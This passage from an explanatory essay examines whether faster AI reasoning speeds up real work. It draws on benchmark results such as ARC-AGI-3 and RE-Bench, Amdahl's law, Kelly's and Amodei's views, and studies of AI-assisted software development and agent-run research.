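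Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks designed to mislead, including simple counting questions that contained irrelevant numbers. Several models did worse the longer they reasoned. Some became more distracted by the irrelevant details, while others applied the method for a familiar problem that looked similar. Because the tasks were deliberately misleading, the results don't show how common the effect is in ordinary use.

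Better training can give the same result with less thinking. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model did better than o3 while producing 50 to 80% fewer tokens. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, no language model was known, as of April 2026, to have reached competition level in chess by reasoning about the game in words. But some much smaller networks trained only on chess play at about grandmaster level without such reasoning.

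### One model with two harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. A player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses, the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work remains available. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed, also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long histories so that they still fitted. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a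 setting that controls how much reasoning the model does. The costs are for the whole test.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

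With the Standard harness, increasing the thinking budget from low effort to maximum raised the score by 45 points, though the last two steps added only eight of those points. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off in this way as thinking time increases. A small budget produced a lower score than no budget, and ARC Prize gives no reason for this.

Changing the harness mattered more. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning on the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness by 34 points. On the games that both setups solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster, so its advantage did not come from more computation. With reasoning switched off, there was presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from keeping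 a fuller record of what had already happened.

Because the chips and the trained weights were the same throughout, the results are unusually clean evidence that architecture can matter more than thinking time. They also fit Bostrom's point that working memory limits a mind separately from speed. However, all six scores on the adapter are too close to 100% to measure whether extra thinking helps. The games are also small and have fixed rules, so an accurate record of past moves helps a lot. ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it treats them all alike.

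Other models have benefited too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and compressing its history tripled the score of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a larger gain for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95% with Strands Agents' own harness. The company has an interest in that result, and no independent group has confirmed it.

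### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers can measure improvements in design by how much less computation a new method needs to match an old result. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that training a network to recognise images as well as AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, took 44 times less computation seven years later, a halving about every 16 months.

Language models seem to have improved faster. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the same computer can do nearly three times as much useful training each year as it could the year before. They also concluded that growth in computation had contributed more to progress than better algorithms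 had.

Later work suggests that the gains from better design and from more computation are hard to separate, because the value of a design depends on how much computation is available. Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues (2025) tested many of the individual improvements on small models. Together with others from published research, these reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 100, whereas earlier estimates implied a factor of about 22,000. The researchers attribute most of the difference to a few changes whose benefit grows with the size of the model, above all the replacement of older networks by the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows from modest to enormous as computation increases, just as a better chess heuristic saves more in a deeper search.

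All three studies count the total operations in training. Their results would be the same for one very fast processor as for thousands of slower ones, so they cannot show whether fast parts are necessary.

### People and AI under the same time limit

In November 2024, the research organisation METR published RE-Bench, which gives people and AI agents (language models that can use a computer) the same tasks and the same amount of time. The seven tasks are in AI research, such as making code run faster or training a small model to perform better. Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin and colleagues recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

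| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | the best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | the experts were slightly ahead |
| 32 hours | the experts scored twice as high as the best agents |

The agents, built on models from 2024, could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than a person, and this speed gave them the lead over two hours. They used longer periods poorly, scoring best when the researchers divided the time into many short attempts, each started afresh, and kept the highest score. The experts kept learning from their results, and over 32 hours this ability to build on earlier work mattered more than the agents' speed.

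OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, found a similar reversal over a longer period. The task was to reproduce the results of recent AI papers without seeing the original code. On a subset of three papers, OpenAI's o1 led researchers with doctoral training in the early hours, but the researchers overtook it after about 24 hours. At 48 hours, their best attempts scored 41% and o1 scored 27%.

Programming contests later in 2025 produced closer results, and then wins for the machines. In July, an OpenAI system came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak in a ten-hour final in Tokyo run by the contest site AtCoder. Competitors had to find the best approximate solution to a problem too large to solve exactly. In September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit of the International Collegiate Programming Contest's world finals, while the best student team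 solved 11. In December, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI finished first among about 800 entrants in a four-hour AtCoder contest.

These contests measure what a system can achieve before a deadline, and for that purpose the machines' speed is a fair advantage. They are less useful for separating speed from quality. A company can run many copies of a model at once, and an equal time limit doesn't restrict how much computation each side uses. The agents also improved during 2025 through both better training and longer thinking. Contest problems suit fast systems too, because the full question is available at the start and a program can check a proposed answer within seconds or minutes. In most jobs, it takes longer to find out whether an idea was good.

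## Observations of how far fast AI speeds up real work

Outside of tests, a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow, and an engineer may have to wait for colleagues to check a change. The value of fast electronic thinking therefore depends partly on how much of the work is thinking.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that enough intelligence could solve scientific problems by thought alone. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he imagines that a machine more intelligent than any person appears on 12 February 2045. He expects little to happen the next day, because the machine would still lack most of the data it needed.

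Kelly argues that nobody can work out how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers. Someone has to run experiments on living cells, and faster thinking does not speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times more intelligent would learn nothing new about subatomic particles until someone built a collider. A computer could simulate a cell at high speed, but researchers would have to check the simulation against real cells, which takes days at least and often years. Kelly accepts that AI would accelerate science and ask questions no person would think of, but he denies that the discoveries would be instant.

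This is the case in Hutter's analysis where the agent speeds up and its environment does not. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, accepts that science needs experiments but doubts that it needs as many as people run. It points out that people often have the evidence for a discovery long before they make it. Lenses were common in Europe by about 1300, for example, but nobody described cells until 1665. Poor glass and a lack of interest probably caused some of that delay, so better thinking could not have eliminated all of it.

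The reply also lists ways to get results sooner, including running experiments in parallel and prioritising the most useful ones. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each.

Suppose one of 1,024 genes causes a defect in cultured cells, and each experiment takes a week. Testing the genes one at a time could take almost 20 years. If one experiment can switch off half the remaining candidates together, ten experiments will find the gene in ten weeks. A laboratory that can test every gene separately at the same time needs only one week. Kelly is right that thinking cannot shorten the search to less than a week, but choosing experiments well can save nearly all of the 20 years.

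*Think Twice* is much less convincing when it suggests that a superintelligence might have decades to think while a single neuron fires. Fitting 20 years into a millisecond would require a speed-up of about 600 billion times, which is tens of thousands of times larger than Bostrom's ten-million-fold gap between neurons and processors.

Simulation has already replaced some laboratory work. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict a protein's structure in minutes, while measuring one often takes months. AlphaFold has saved researchers a great deal of time by learning from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured, slowly, over half a century.

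### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, takes a position between Kelly and those who expect instant change. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of a model that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He thinks physical and practical limits would prevent them from transforming the world in days, but he also rejects the view that they would add little.

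Amodei argues that more intelligence speeds up a project only until something else holds it back. Cells and animals respond at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have more theories than experiments can test. Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Legal rules and customs slow work down, and the laws of physics set absolute limits. He expects these obstacles to matter most at first, since an intelligent system could gradually find ways around many of them, for instance by replacing an animal experiment with a test on cells.

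For biology, he predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold speed-up. He argues that major discoveries, usually new tools or techniques, come about once a year and together drive more than half of all progress in the field. A few researchers make many of these discoveries, which suggests to him that the discoveries depend more on skill than on luck or long experiments. Many also come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes.

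These are reasonable signs that better thinking would help, though successful researchers may keep succeeding partly because they have better laboratories and colleagues. The examples concern insight more than speed. A biologist might have noticed CRISPR's uses sooner by thinking a hundred times faster, or by having better ideas at the usual speed.

Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and too many would have to succeed at the first attempt. Even his tenfold prediction depends on faster clinical trials. He allows about a year for each new drug, citing the nine months that COVID-19 vaccines took to win approval, and says effective drugs need smaller trials. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he says drugs usually take 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory process. At that rate, a drug discovered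 at the start of his 5-to-10-year period might not reach patients before the period ended. He writes that without reform AI will "simply jam or overload this system", and he wants regulators to prepare to accept simulations in place of some tests.

Amodei's later statements put more emphasis on speed. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also repeated that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. If governments adopted them, they would be deliberately creating a bottleneck in AI development for safety. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he has a financial interest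 in these forecasts, and he calls the predictions in the 2024 essay guesses.

### Amdahl's law

The effect of a fixed bottleneck follows from a rule that the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show the limits of parallel computers. Let *f* be the share of a project's time that cannot be sped up, and let everything else run *k* times faster. If the project originally took one unit of time, it now takes *f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*, so the overall speed-up is

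*S* = 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*).

As *k* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches 1/*f*. If 20% of a project cannot be sped up, the whole project can become at most five times faster, however fast the rest becomes.

| Share that cannot be sped up | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster | Rest infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
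| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.98 times | 5 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

If 20% of the original time is fixed and the rest of the work is done 10 times faster, the whole job is done 3.6 times faster. Doing the rest 1,000 times faster raises the overall gain to 5.0. Halving the fixed share to 10%, and doing the other 90% 10 times faster, raises it more, to 5.3.

Moderna's designers settled on the genetic sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, about 340 days later. Instant design would have saved less than 1% of that time. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all of it, and faster thinking about the sequence could not shorten them, which is the limit Kelly describes.

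Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same. In the gene example, a better choice of experiments removed most of the waiting, so *f* was not fixed. The law also covers only the time one project takes, not how many projects can run at once. If laboratories had enough staff and equipment to test ten times as many drugs, patients could get ten times as many new treatments each year, even if each drug took as long as before. Amodei relies on both possibilities when he predicts a tenfold gain.

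### Software development

Software is a good place to look for large speedups, because a programmer's experiments usually run in seconds or minutes. According to an account from July 2026, AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days. Porting a program means rewriting it for a different language or system while keeping its behaviour the same.

Porting a program takes relatively little judgement about what to build, because the original defines the correct behaviour and its tests can check the new version automatically. The Bun port is therefore good evidence that fast AI can finish a large, well-specified job quickly. It does not give an exact speed-up, because no human team did the same port for comparison. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so the company also had an interest in the result.

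Most programming work is less clearly specified. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief asked staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are code changes that a programmer submits for others to check and merge into the main program. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. To account for other trends, they used colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group.

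Pull requests per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline, but meeting the target took ten months. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept growing with experience. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase, and the extra changes were larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, and He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an average.

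Language models write far faster than people, yet output here only doubled. By Amdahl's law, if half of the work stayed at its old speed, even instant coding would at most double output. Checking was part of that slower work. The load on each human reviewer also doubled, automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

A bottleneck like this can get worse as the rest of the work speeds up. In a standard model of a queue, where work arrives at random, an item takes an average of 1/(*μ* − *λ*) days to get through, including waiting, where *μ* is the number a reviewer can handle per day and *λ* is the number that arrive. If a reviewer can handle 10 changes a day and receives 4.5, each change takes an average of about 0.18 days. If the number arriving doubles to 9, the average rises to a full day. The company could avoid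 such delays by checking less carefully or letting software do more of the checking, and it did some of both. Later repairs and reversals of faulty changes did not become more common, which is reassuring, although some faults take longer to appear.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a related change in a larger set of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People continued to review about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but they wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of pull requests. Reviewers may have looked less closely, or the code may have needed fewer corrections, and comment counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

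Human reading speed limits how fast people can review code, but they review it because they do not fully trust the judgement of the AI that wrote it. If they did, they could skip most of the checking and the bottleneck would largely disappear. The study therefore cannot separate a limit of speed from a limit of judgement. However, the gains were mostly in newer codebases, with almost none in old ones, although the AI presumably writes just as fast in both. This points away from speed as the limit. Old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, so missing knowledge is a plausible explanation.

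The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found an even larger gap between activity and results. In September 2026 they reported that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases, the versions that developers publish for users, by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

These two figures would fit Amdahl's law if coding had originally taken about 36% of the time needed for a release and had become 2.8 times faster:

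1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3.

The gap between coding activity and releases could mean that testing and other work held developers back. It could also mean that much of the extra code was not worth releasing, which would imply poor judgement about what to write. The weak response in downloads suggests that users may also have had little need for more software. Activity and release counts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but they do show that neither the amount of code nor the speed of writing it is a good measure of useful work.

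### Anthropic's reports on its own work

Anthropic has reported a much larger speedup on a narrower task. In the company's own test, its AI model Claude improved a piece of code for training a model until the code ran about 52 times as fast. But Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in its overall pace of development.

The two figures measure different things. The 52-fold gain is an increase in how fast the finished code runs, and it does not mean that Claude did the programming 52 times faster than a person. Code of this kind is also easy to improve by trial and error, because the computer can time every version. Even if AI had made some share of Anthropic's work 52 times faster, the company's pace would have doubled only if that share was at least

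(1 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/52) ≈ 51%.

Even a very large speedup on some tasks will less than double the overall speed if those tasks make up less than half of the work.

In Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei estimated that coding models were making the whole development process perhaps 15 to 20% faster, compared with about 5% six months earlier. He also said that AI was already writing 90% of the code in some places, including Anthropic, but called this "a very weak criterion" because engineers also set up systems, test features and decide what to build.

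By Amdahl's law, overall work speeds up by 20% if AI does a sixth of it instantly or a third of it at twice the usual speed. We can't tell which happened from the total alone. In the same interview, Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law and said that Anthropic was trying to remove the remaining obstacles. He expected the gain to keep growing. His September essay describes much faster progress since the summer, but its opening account of the acceleration gives no figure comparable to the earlier estimate.

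Anthropic's published totals do not separate delays from training runs and other experiments, which are a limit of speed outside the AI, from delays in deciding which ideas to pursue, which are a limit of judgement. It is therefore unclear which limit the figures mainly reflect. They are also the company's estimate of its own productivity, which is weaker evidence than an outside comparison.

### Research projects that agents did alone

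Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested judgement more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They asked AI agents to answer the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the results. The researchers who had spent months on each question then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

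Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for computing experiments. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They said the agents had chosen data and experiments without good reasons and had drawn conclusions that the evidence did not support.

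The agents' early ideas were close to those of the original authors. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets, many of them artificial or selected by hand, and treated weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times. These reviewers identified many of the problems that the human experts later found, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

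This is the clearest case in the field evidence of agents being limited by their judgement. Both agents finished with hours to spare and spent less than half of their budget for running the model, so neither limit stopped them. Running the same agents ten times faster would have produced the same poor papers sooner. Making them use the rest of the budget might have helped a little, since experiments with thinking budgets often find that longer reasoning improves results, but their many rounds of revision had not led them to a better approach.

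The test was small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred the methods they had used themselves. Blind review would have avoided that bias, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that it is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The researchers also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and the software OpenAI designed for it. The second agent made nearly all the same mistakes, so the first agent's software probably didn't cause them. Newer models may do better, and the group plans to run the test on more papers with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.
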